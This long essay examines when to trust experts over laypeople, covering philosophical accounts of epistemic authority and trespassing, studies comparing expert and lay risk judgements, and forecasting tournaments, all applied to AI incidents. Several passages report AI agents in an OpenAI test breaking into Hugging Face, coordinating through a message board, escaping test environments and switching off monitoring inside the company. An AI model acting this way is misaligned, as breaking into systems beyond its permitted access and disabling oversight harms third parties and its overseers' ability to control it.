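A reader who has found a specialist she trusts still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace the reader's own reasons if the reader conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working it out herself. The reader still remembers her reasons but stops weighing them, much as a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.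 Zagzebski denies that the reader gives up her autonomy, since in her view conscientious self-government requires believing on authority in such cases.

The main argument for replacing one's own judgment with a specialist's comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a specialist answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, a reader answers 60% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the specialist will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If the reader always adopts the specialist's answer, she is right 90% of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she is right only 75% of the time.

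Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that readers could do better than 90% by overruling a specialist only when they know the specialist is wrong, rather than at random. To notice such a case, a reader has to compare the specialist's claim with everything else she knows, which Zagzebski tells her not to do. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the order seems outrageous only because the patient is still weighing it against other evidence. She also objects that members of a cult could conscientiously judge their leader to be an authority, and that a reader whose two authorities contradict each other has no way to choose between them.

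Lackey thinks of experts as advisers whose testimony is always one piece of evidence among others, as it is for a jury that hears experts from both sides. Their testimony can still be strong enough to outweigh all the reader's other evidence. This view fits the arithmetic of likelihood ratios and explains why Zagzebski's rule often does no harm. A reader who knows nothing about server logs has almost no evidence to weigh against a forensic specialist's account of them, but she has much more to weigh against the same specialist's opinion of what the government should do. Zagzebski's rule also fails for the question of whether incidents like this will recur, because qualified people disagree about it.

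Advisers have to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, but who knows this only from a competent colleague who didn't give her the reasons. The diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks the oncologist shouldn't assert it flatly as the patient's expert, because she couldn't respond if he challenged it. An AI researcher who has read only the headlines and calls the intrusion terrifying on television is in the same position. An interviewer could find this out by asking how the agents reached the internet.

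Lackey also suggests that laypeople can judge who explains a subject clearly and listens well, even when they can't tell who is right. These qualities are a weaker guide than she implies, because a clear explanation can be wrong. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority view against her criticisms.

Zagzebski's account does provide a useful test of whether someone is deferring at all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains that a person who believes something on authority would have had equal reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that. A reader who accepts Martin's judgement when he is calm, but would have ignored him if he had been alarmed, is only using him to support an opinion she already had.

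### Specialists outside their field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such therapies and concluded that they didn't have the claimed benefits. Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgement in a field where he lacks either the evidence or the skills to interpret it.

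Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is why the dinosaurs died out, which involves geology, climate science and several other subjects. Nearly every question about an AI incident is also hybridized, except what happened and in what order, and specialists in computer security and in AI can both trespass without noticing.

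Martin's essay shows how easily this happens. He says that nobody should test attacking agents without watching them in real time and being able to stop them, which is well within his expertise. In the escape alleged in September, OpenAI was quick to notice but slow to stop the run, which supports requiring both. Martin also says that the agents "don't understand what they're doing", which is a claim about AI, and that conditions like those in the tests are unlikely to occur in the real world yet. Judging the second claim takes knowledge of both security and AI. In October, OpenAI reported that agents had switched off monitoring inside the company. This didn't involve a break-in at another organisation, but it suggests that the problem wasn't confined to tests of hacking ability.

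Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was also outside his field when he wrote in July that he thought the agents were looking for an answer key. Most of them already had the answer, but he was close on the broader point that they were trying to succeed at the task in ways OpenAI hadn't intended.

According to Ballantyne, trespassers can defend themselves by showing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills transfer. He thinks these defences rarely succeed. Skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. Similarly, a security engineer's habit of asking what an intruder could reach applies to AI agents as well as to people. But having a transferable skill doesn't give someone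 the other field's evidence, so the engineer would still have to learn what training does to a model.

Ballantyne advises trespassers to learn the other field or stop giving confident answers to questions that need it. Specialists can also make their claims conditional. A security engineer who says "If training caused this behaviour, fixing one sandbox won't stop it" commits to much less than one who says "This will happen again". *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) quotes a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken that experts should qualify what they say outside their field if listeners might take it for expert testimony.

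Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but say they must also know how and to whom to defer. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never properly explains who decides which field belongs to which experts, and that he overlooks the benefits of outsiders. OpenAI's response to the June alert supports the second objection. An AI researcher who intruded on the discussion might have seen why the agents' message board mattered, even with no experience of responding to a break-in. Ballantyne could agree, since he objects to confident opinions about another field, not to asking questions in it.

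### What laypeople know that specialists don't

The British sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known case for lay knowledge in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. It at first expected the restrictions to last three weeks, but some farms remained under them until 2012. Scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as clay does, but plants could still absorb it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and the sheep kept eating those plants.

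The farmers didn't know the chemistry of caesium, but they knew their sheep and their land. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a treatment for the ground, the farmers objected that hill sheep lose condition when penned in. The scientists had treated the farmers as people to inform rather than learn from, but they later gave up the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

In an AI incident, the closest equivalents to the farmers are people who know the places where an agent might do damage. A hospital clerk may know that her whole ward shares one password and that nobody has practised working without the computers. Neither a security engineer at another company nor an AI researcher would know that, and it helps in judging the wider implications of an incident. But it doesn't explain why an agent attacks a network. The farmers had also worked with sheep all their lives,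 while most people have never watched an AI agent work unsupervised for days.

The specialists in Wynne's Cumbria study were too reassuring, and the laypeople were right to doubt them, so the study is also a poor argument for public calm. If it supports any reaction to AI incidents, it supports taking practical objections seriously when a specialist says everything is under control.

### Values and the public's say

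Another defence of the public, which doesn't assume it has special knowledge, is that specialists leave out things people reasonably care about if they measure a danger by expected deaths. Experiments by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggest that laypeople also consider whether those at risk agreed to the risk, share in the benefits, and have any control. On this argument, a layperson who disagrees with a specialist about how bad a risk is may still understand the facts.

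Martin says of the Hugging Face intrusion that "no one suffered here" and that the real-world harm was negligible, or arguably zero. But Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. OpenAI stood to gain from the results, while Hugging Face had to deal with intruders it couldn't switch off. Someone could accept everything Martin says about the damage and still think that a serious wrong had occurred. Professional experience doesn't give Martin, or an alarmed AI researcher, the authority to settle that question for other people.

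It is hard to see who would have authority on the moral questions about an incident. In a passage that Lackey quotes, the philosopher Sarah McGrath says that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent, uncontroversial check on who gets things right, and that no such check exists for moral expertise. Investigators can check a forensic specialist's claim about a server against the logs, but they have no comparable way to check whether someone has given consent too much weight.

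Still, most proposals mix values with facts. Martin wants the law to hold an agent's owner responsible for what it does, as many countries hold parents responsible for badly behaved children. Voters, legislators and courts should decide whether that is fair. But how much the law could achieve depends partly on whether investigators can reliably trace an agent to its owner, which is a technical question the public shouldn't settle by vote. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

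The argument from values also applies only to judgements that people have made. Someone who has read about the intrusion and thinks better AI is worth an occasional break-in has weighed the risk, so a specialist who disagrees needs a moral argument as well as a technical one. But a specialist who is alarmed on behalf of someone who has never heard of the intrusion isn't overriding that person's values, because that person hasn't yet judged whether the risk is acceptable.

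## Studies comparing expert and lay judgements of risk

Hardwig thought experts were less likely to be wrong wherever sustained inquiry works. Psychologists can test this by asking experts and laypeople the same questions about danger and scoring the answers, but they have rarely done so. They have mostly studied whether the two groups differ, not which is right.

### Thirty hazards

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known comparison, *Rating the Risks*, in 1979. They asked 15 experts and three groups of laypeople to rate the risk of dying, across American society as a whole, from 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, surgery, nuclear power and spray cans. The laypeople were students, members of the League of Women Voters, and members of the Active Club, an organisation of business and professional people who do community work. Participants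 gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the rest against it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky as that item.

The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. Compared with the laypeople, the experts rated nuclear power as much less risky, and surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power as more risky.

The researchers could find estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings correlated with those estimates at 0.92, and the lay groups' ratings at between 0.50 and 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Many later writers took this as proof that experts see risks more accurately than the public.

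Slovic and his co-authors thought instead that the experts treated "risk" as another word for yearly deaths, while the laypeople had something broader in mind. To find out what, they asked all four groups to rate the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and how much they dread it. The groups mostly agreed on these qualities, but lay ratings of risk closely followed dread and the chance that a mishap would be fatal, while the experts' ratings of risk followed none of the nine. For example, the experts saw the same frightening qualities in nuclear power as everyone else, but didn't count them as risk.

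The nine qualities reduced to two broad dimensions, which psychologists usually call dread and unfamiliarity. An AI agent that breaks into a company nobody told it to attack is unfamiliar, its operators have lost control of it, and the victims never agreed to the risk. Laypeople who looked closely at such an incident would probably rate it as risky even if it had little chance of leading to deaths. Their alarm would be weak evidence that deaths were likely, though it might express a fair objection to having the risk imposed on them. If they looked closely and stayed calm, that would be more informative, because incidents with these qualities tend to alarm people.

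Some of the death estimates were also less reliable than others. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The researchers contrasted these answers with the Reactor Safety Study, an American government analysis that put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in a given year. Those numbers came from specialists' models because there was no record of such accidents to count. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reported that later official reviewers were "certain" that the analysis had understated its uncertainty. Of the 30 hazards, nuclear power is probably the most like an AI catastrophe, because a disaster would be rare and enormous, but it is also the hazard for which the supposedly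 correct answer was least certain.

### What the comparisons left out

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies they could find that compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately.

The objections to the 1979 study are hard to answer. It had only 15 experts, and probably none of them was an expert in all of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The researchers also scored everyone against death statistics without making clear to the laypeople that deaths were the standard. A layperson who thought "risk" included whether people had a choice would have scored worse for answering a different question, even if she knew the death rates.

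The other studies questioned toxicologists, nuclear scientists, computer scientists and other professionals, but almost none checked who was right. Rowe and Wright also found that the more recent ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences. Slovic and his colleagues discovered in the early 1990s that Americans' perceptions of environmental health risks varied by race and sex, according to Science News' *Risky Business*. If a panel of toxicologists is mostly male and the lay sample is half female, a gap between them may reflect sex rather than expertise. One of the lay groups in 1979, for example, came from the League of Women Voters. Comparisons of AI researchers with the general public have the same problem unless the laypeople are similar to the researchers in age, sex and education.

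In most of the nine studies, the experts saw less risk than the public did. The 1979 study was an exception, since its experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than every lay group did. In another exception, undergraduates rated the political riskiness of countries much as professional analysts did. AI specialists who are more alarmed than the public therefore differ from the experts in most of these studies. Their alarm might deserve more weight if professionals usually played down the dangers of their own field, but the studies can't establish that they do, because the experts may have been right to see less risk.

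Rowe and Wright found only that almost nobody had properly tested whether experts judge risk better than lay people. Their conclusion is easy to misread as a finding that experts are no better.

### Underwriters against students

A better test needed people whose work involves estimating the risk of death. In 1978, the psychologist James Shanteau had suggested life insurance analysts, in a comment on *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), a study of laypeople. The study found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. They also exaggerate particular causes, such as homicide, which participants thought killed about as many Americans as strokes did. Strokes killed about 11 times as many.

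News coverage may partly explain why the public misjudges risks. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of deaths closely followed the numbers the papers reported, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers. The influence could run in either direction, since editors also print what readers already care about. Still, someone who follows AI through the news will hear about the most dramatic incidents and almost none of the alerts that a company's staff investigated and closed.

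Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) were the first to follow Shanteau's suggestion. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, they compared life underwriters, who assess applicants for insurance, with university students. They avoided the word "risk" and asked directly about frequencies. Participants estimated how likely people are to die of various conditions, and how likely someone with a condition is to die of it. The chief underwriter said the second kind of estimate captured the essence of his daily work.

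The underwriters did slightly better than the students overall. When both groups gave direct estimates, the students did no worse on either question. Both groups then compared the conditions in pairs, judging which was deadlier and by how much. The underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one condition was. They also seemed slightly better at picking the deadlier one, but that difference could have been due to chance. Both groups put conditions in roughly the right order, overestimated the chance of dying from them, and underestimated the gaps between mild and deadly conditions.

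If this pattern holds for AI incidents, a specialist's claim that one incident is worse than another deserves more trust than any percentage she gives for either. Nobody seems to have shown that it does, and underwriting is very different from AI research.

The same researchers explained the result in a later review of the field, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009). Underwriters rarely find out whether they were right, since an applicant they should have turned down may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Senior underwriters assess trainees by how closely the trainees' judgements match their own, so the profession could pass on a shared mistake without noticing. An AI researcher who learns mainly from respected colleagues what to worry about, or what not to worry about, is in a similar position.

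The researchers chose underwriters because the task seemed to suit their expertise so well. They inferred that underwriting must be hard to learn from experience only after seeing the disappointing scores, which weakens the explanation. It does have some independent support, because underwriters wait a long time for feedback. But the 2001 review, the 2002 experiment and the 2009 chapter all come from the same small group of researchers, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence against experts. By 2009 the group was complaining that people had accepted the superiority of experts so readily that no one appeared to have tried to research the subject further.

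### Experts who go beyond their data

Experts can know a subject well and still not notice what is missing from their picture of it. Slovic and colleagues showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each one caused. Some students saw a version without the starting system, ignition and mischief. Based on the answers of those who saw the full diagram, these students should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", but they attributed only about a third of that share.

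The researchers then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

The two companies' July statements about Hugging Face were also incomplete, because they left out the agents' message board. A security engineer ought to notice this omission more easily than a lay reader, but one would have expected the same of the mechanics who were shown an incomplete diagram. Specialists who judge an incident from a short public statement may be overconfident in either direction.

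In a smaller test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 tries. The engineers probably shared methods and assumptions, so the result is weaker evidence against any one of them than it looks, but it suggests that asking seven experts instead of one may not help much.

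In one experiment, when laypeople gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 73% of the time. Slovic and colleagues concluded that experts may be as prone to overconfidence as laypeople once they have to go beyond their data and rely on judgement. They based this conclusion on a handful of examples, some of which they called anecdotal.

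### When experience makes someone an expert

Some experts are very good at judging probabilities. Weather forecasters, the usual example, are very well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain. In an earlier review, two of the underwriter researchers found six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly. Wright and colleagues think two conditions explain most of the difference. The question has to fall within the expert's actual work and use a familiar format, and the task has to be learnable, meaning that good data or regular feedback let people discover and correct their mistakes.

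Feedback doesn't always improve judgement. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands come up, probably because they had no reason to notice. Feedback can also mislead when a prediction affects the outcome. Wright and colleagues repeat the example of a busy waiter who gives worse service to customers he expects to tip badly. They tip badly, so he thinks he is a good judge of customers. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

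Shanteau compared professions and argued in the early 1990s that experts do well when their tasks are repetitive and fairly predictable, when feedback is available, and when the subject is physical things rather than human behaviour. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reduced this to two conditions in 2009. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had enough practice to learn those cues. Their agreement is more convincing because they started from opposite sides, Kahneman from experts' errors and Klein from the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters. They also pointed out that professionals can be skilled at only some parts of their job and may not know where their skill ends.

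### Diagnosing an intrusion

Security engineers who work out how an intruder got in meet both conditions reasonably well. Break-ins are common, many use familiar methods, and the engineers can check their explanations against server logs or try the attack themselves. They often learn within days or weeks whether they were right. This is good reason to expect their judgement to be better than a layperson's, though neither the underwriter study nor the earlier ones tested anything like this work.

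An investigator who dismisses an alert and hears nothing more can't tell whether it was harmless or the intruder went unnoticed. So she will probably be better at explaining intrusions she knows about than at judging which alerts are safe to ignore. AI agents may also behave differently from the human attackers she learned from. Few investigators before 2026 had any practice with hundreds of agents leaving one another messages.

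The staff who responded to OpenAI's alert in June fit this pattern. They traced the activity correctly, which is the kind of diagnosis people learn through experience. But when they advised letting the test continue, they had to judge what the agents might do next, and they had far less experience of that.

Predictions about whether agents will escape from their test environments again fall somewhere in between. In 2026 such escapes became frequent enough that forecasters could soon check their predictions about the next few months and start learning from their mistakes. The companies' own staff are best placed to learn, because they see incidents that outsiders don't. If California's figures are right, outside specialists have been learning from only about a third of OpenAI's losses of control.

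### Judging whether an incident foreshadows catastrophe

Specialists have almost no feedback on whether an AI incident is an early sign of catastrophe, because nobody has watched a series of AI incidents and seen which of them led to one. A researcher could study AI for 20 years without finding out whether any such judgement was correct. The waiter's problem applies here as well, because someone whose warning led a company to fix its systems can't tell whether a disaster would have happened otherwise. Colleagues who told everyone not to worry can't tell either, though they will feel that events have proved them right.

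Wright and colleagues expect experts to do about as badly as laypeople, with similar biases, when they face one-off questions without feedback. Their example is British experts' predictions in the early 1990s of how many people would catch "mad cow disease" from infected beef. The experts predicted the later deaths poorly, and politicians used their predictions selectively to calm the public.

The idea that specialists would judge an AI catastrophe better than the public remains an expectation, because the research comparing experts with laypeople can't settle it. To score anyone's accuracy, the researchers needed hazards with known death rates, and those are mostly hazards people have lived with for a long time. They also asked for quick estimates from general knowledge, whereas an AI specialist may have spent weeks reading about an incident. A small gap between underwriters and students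 over familiar illnesses is therefore weak evidence of how large the gap would be over AI agents. But it does undermine the assumption that professional experience with a danger makes someone much better at estimating the risk.

If the expectation is right, a specialist's claim that an incident does or doesn't foreshadow catastrophe, made without supporting evidence, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. This doesn't justify the public's calm, since laypeople have had no feedback on the question either. Hearing both groups should leave a reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe largely unchanged.

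Specialists know facts that bear on the probability of a catastrophe, such as whether newer models hide their actions more often than older ones did. One way to use this knowledge is to ask them for the probability of each step leading to catastrophe and multiply the results. Wright and colleagues report that this method makes people's probabilities more consistent with one another, but in the one direct test they describe, the combined forecasts were no better calibrated than forecasts made in a single judgement. If the estimates for the steps are all too high or all too low, multiplying them makes the error larger.

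A reader can still accept the specialist's report that agents coordinated, and give some weight to her view that newer models do it more. But neither the reader nor the specialist has had any practice at estimating the probability of catastrophe from this evidence.

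## Forecasting records of experts, generalists and the public

People can practise estimating probabilities by predicting whether events will happen by a deadline and having their answers scored. Philip Tetlock, an American political psychologist, collected and scored such predictions for almost twenty years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists gave him some 28,000 predictions.

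A typical question offered three outcomes, such as an economy growing by less than 1.75%, by between 1.75% and 3.25%, or by more than 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock checked how well calibrated the experts were, and whether they gave more points to outcomes that happened than to those that didn't.

The experts did barely better than a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance, which Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), he and his co-author Dan Gardner recount that the average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did better than everyone.

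Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for uninformed people, did far worse than the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, rightly complains that commentators rarely mention this, and many people have taken Tetlock's results as proof that expertise is worthless. According to a chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, experts forecasting within their own speciality did about as well as "dilettantes", professionals forecasting outside their field, and exaggerated the chances of rare events more. Gardner and Tetlock think knowledge beyond about the level of "attentive readers of high-quality news outlets" adds little to forecasting accuracy.

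If they are right, a surgeon who follows the news closely might predict the political consequences of an AI incident about as well as an AI researcher, but she would still need a specialist to tell her what the agents did.

In a 2007 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock deliberately left out "dumb questions", which experts would have got right and many other people wrong. The three-way format also prevented absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent. These are fair complaints about the comparison with chance, but they don't explain why the experts did worse than a rule that used no knowledge of politics.

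The experts' style of thinking made a difference to their accuracy, but their credentials and access to classified information did not. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who combined many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate and less confident. When an outcome surprised them, the foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and the hedgehogs by only 19%. Some hedgehogs defended their errors by saying they had made the right mistake, because it is better to be safe than sorry. This smoke detector argument can justify raising an alarm at a low probability, but not stating a higher probability than one believes. When Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for such mistakes, the hedgehogs still scored lower than the foxes.

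Tetlock also found that asking specialists to spell out how something might happen can inflate their probabilities. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then split the question into many detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and the foxes' came to 209%. An expert who lists a dozen ways an AI incident could lead to disaster may likewise come to think disaster more likely than she did before.

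### The first spring of the pandemic

Tetlock's undergraduates were a small part of his study, and his questions were mostly about politics. The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer comparison with AI, because specialists and the public were judging the same unfamiliar danger as it developed. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. Everyone made four predictions about the end of that year. The table gives the median answers, with a separate column for laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

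| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

The experts did better on all four. Both groups expected too few deaths and infections, but the laypeople also thought the virus was several times as deadly to those who caught it as it was. This partly offset their underestimate of infections, so their forecasts of deaths look almost as good as the experts', even though their median estimate of infections was too low by a factor of 25. The public could easily make the same two mistakes about AI agents, by overestimating the harm from a single break-in and underestimating how many there have been.

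For each question, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. Experts' ranges contained 1.8, compared with 0.7 for numerate laypeople and 0.5 for all laypeople. Every group was overconfident, and the least knowledgeable group was the most overconfident. Differences in age and sex, which confounded many older comparisons of risk judgements, didn't explain the gap between experts and laypeople.

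The experts were volunteers from social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists, compared with 65 statisticians. They had little incentive to be accurate. Some outcomes are also uncertain, because the researchers estimated the number of infections from deaths and an estimated fatality rate. But other surveys from that spring had similar results. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people but were still too optimistic. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* reports that in the United States, a panel of 18 experts predicted an average of 20,000 cases by a date when there were 122,653. Only three of the 18 gave an 80% range that included the true number.

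Experts can also overestimate new dangers. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, four of seven published "best case" forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred. Experts' consistent mistake is giving ranges that are too narrow, so when a specialist sounds sure of how an incident will turn out, a reader should usually allow more room for both better and worse outcomes, rather than only adjusting the forecast upwards.

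Recchia and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that the more often experts gave media interviews and advised governments or businesses, the more overconfident they tended to be, so the specialists people hear most may be more overconfident than average. They also warn against assuming that specialists will forecast better than practised generalists, since forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, seem to have outperformed disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19.

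### A tournament about human extinction

Tetlock later identified generalists, known as superforecasters, who had unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and then joined mixed teams. The organisers offered money for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

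The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of human extinction by then at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, and few people changed their minds during four months of discussion.

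In a second project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. It reported that the worried participants, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The worried group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics' odds. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a sceptic's estimate only from 0.12% to 0.36%, and reaching 20% would take almost five independent alarms of that strength. A single incident, such as the one at Hugging Face, would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to close the gap.

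Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which suggests that they had spent a lot of time among people who agreed with them but doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

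Some participants blamed the format. They recalled hastily written notes, teammates they knew only by username, and waits of more than a week for a reply, by which time one participant had forgotten his own reasoning. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end. The tournament therefore measured the opinions of experts willing to argue about extinction for months, whose opinions may differ from those of AI researchers in general.

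Estimates from ordinary people are even harder to use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction caused by AI. The answers were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of unlikely events with their odds. People whose estimates can move that far have no settled opinion about the probability, so a poll that reports one such estimate can't show whether the public is calm about the risk.

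### What the scores showed

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Neither group had expected AI to improve as fast as it did. The table gives the probability each group had put on what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
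| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be weaker evidence of insight than it seems. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may expect a lot from the technologies they work on, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for carbon capture.

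Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse and would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile among the tournament's participants. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Tetlock's experts had also lost to simple rules. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no change would miss the first disaster of any new kind. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so an average of specialists is a better guide than a single specialist.

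The organisers found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts, so they could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, as they had hoped. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not clearly differ in how worried they were about the rest of the century. The superforecasters were calmer about AI than the experts, but neither the superforecasters' good record elsewhere nor the experts' better guesses about benchmarks shows which group is right. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

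### The 2026 panel

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about the *time horizon* of AI models, a measure published by METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success.

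When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted a record of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the record had passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

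The three medians are too close together to tell us much about which group forecasts better. The public sample also leaned towards people who had been active in earlier research, so it was probably better informed than most of the population. The groups differed more when the Institute asked when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same reliability. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Horizons at 50% reliability doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, and if the 80% horizon keeps to that pace, it will reach eight hours early in 2027. The trend could slow, but it would have to slow enormously for the public's median to be right.

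The same thing had happened in an earlier round. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Panellists have started to adjust. When the Institute asked again, nine months later, how much AI will matter by 2040, the average answer on a ten-point scale had risen by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. If most people were calm because they had looked at the latest progress and found it unimpressive, their answers would probably have changed more as the results came in.

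### From capabilities to harm

Experts as a group have underestimated AI progress in scored forecasts. These forecasts therefore give little support to the common practice of dismissing alarmed specialists on the grounds that they exaggerate what AI can do.

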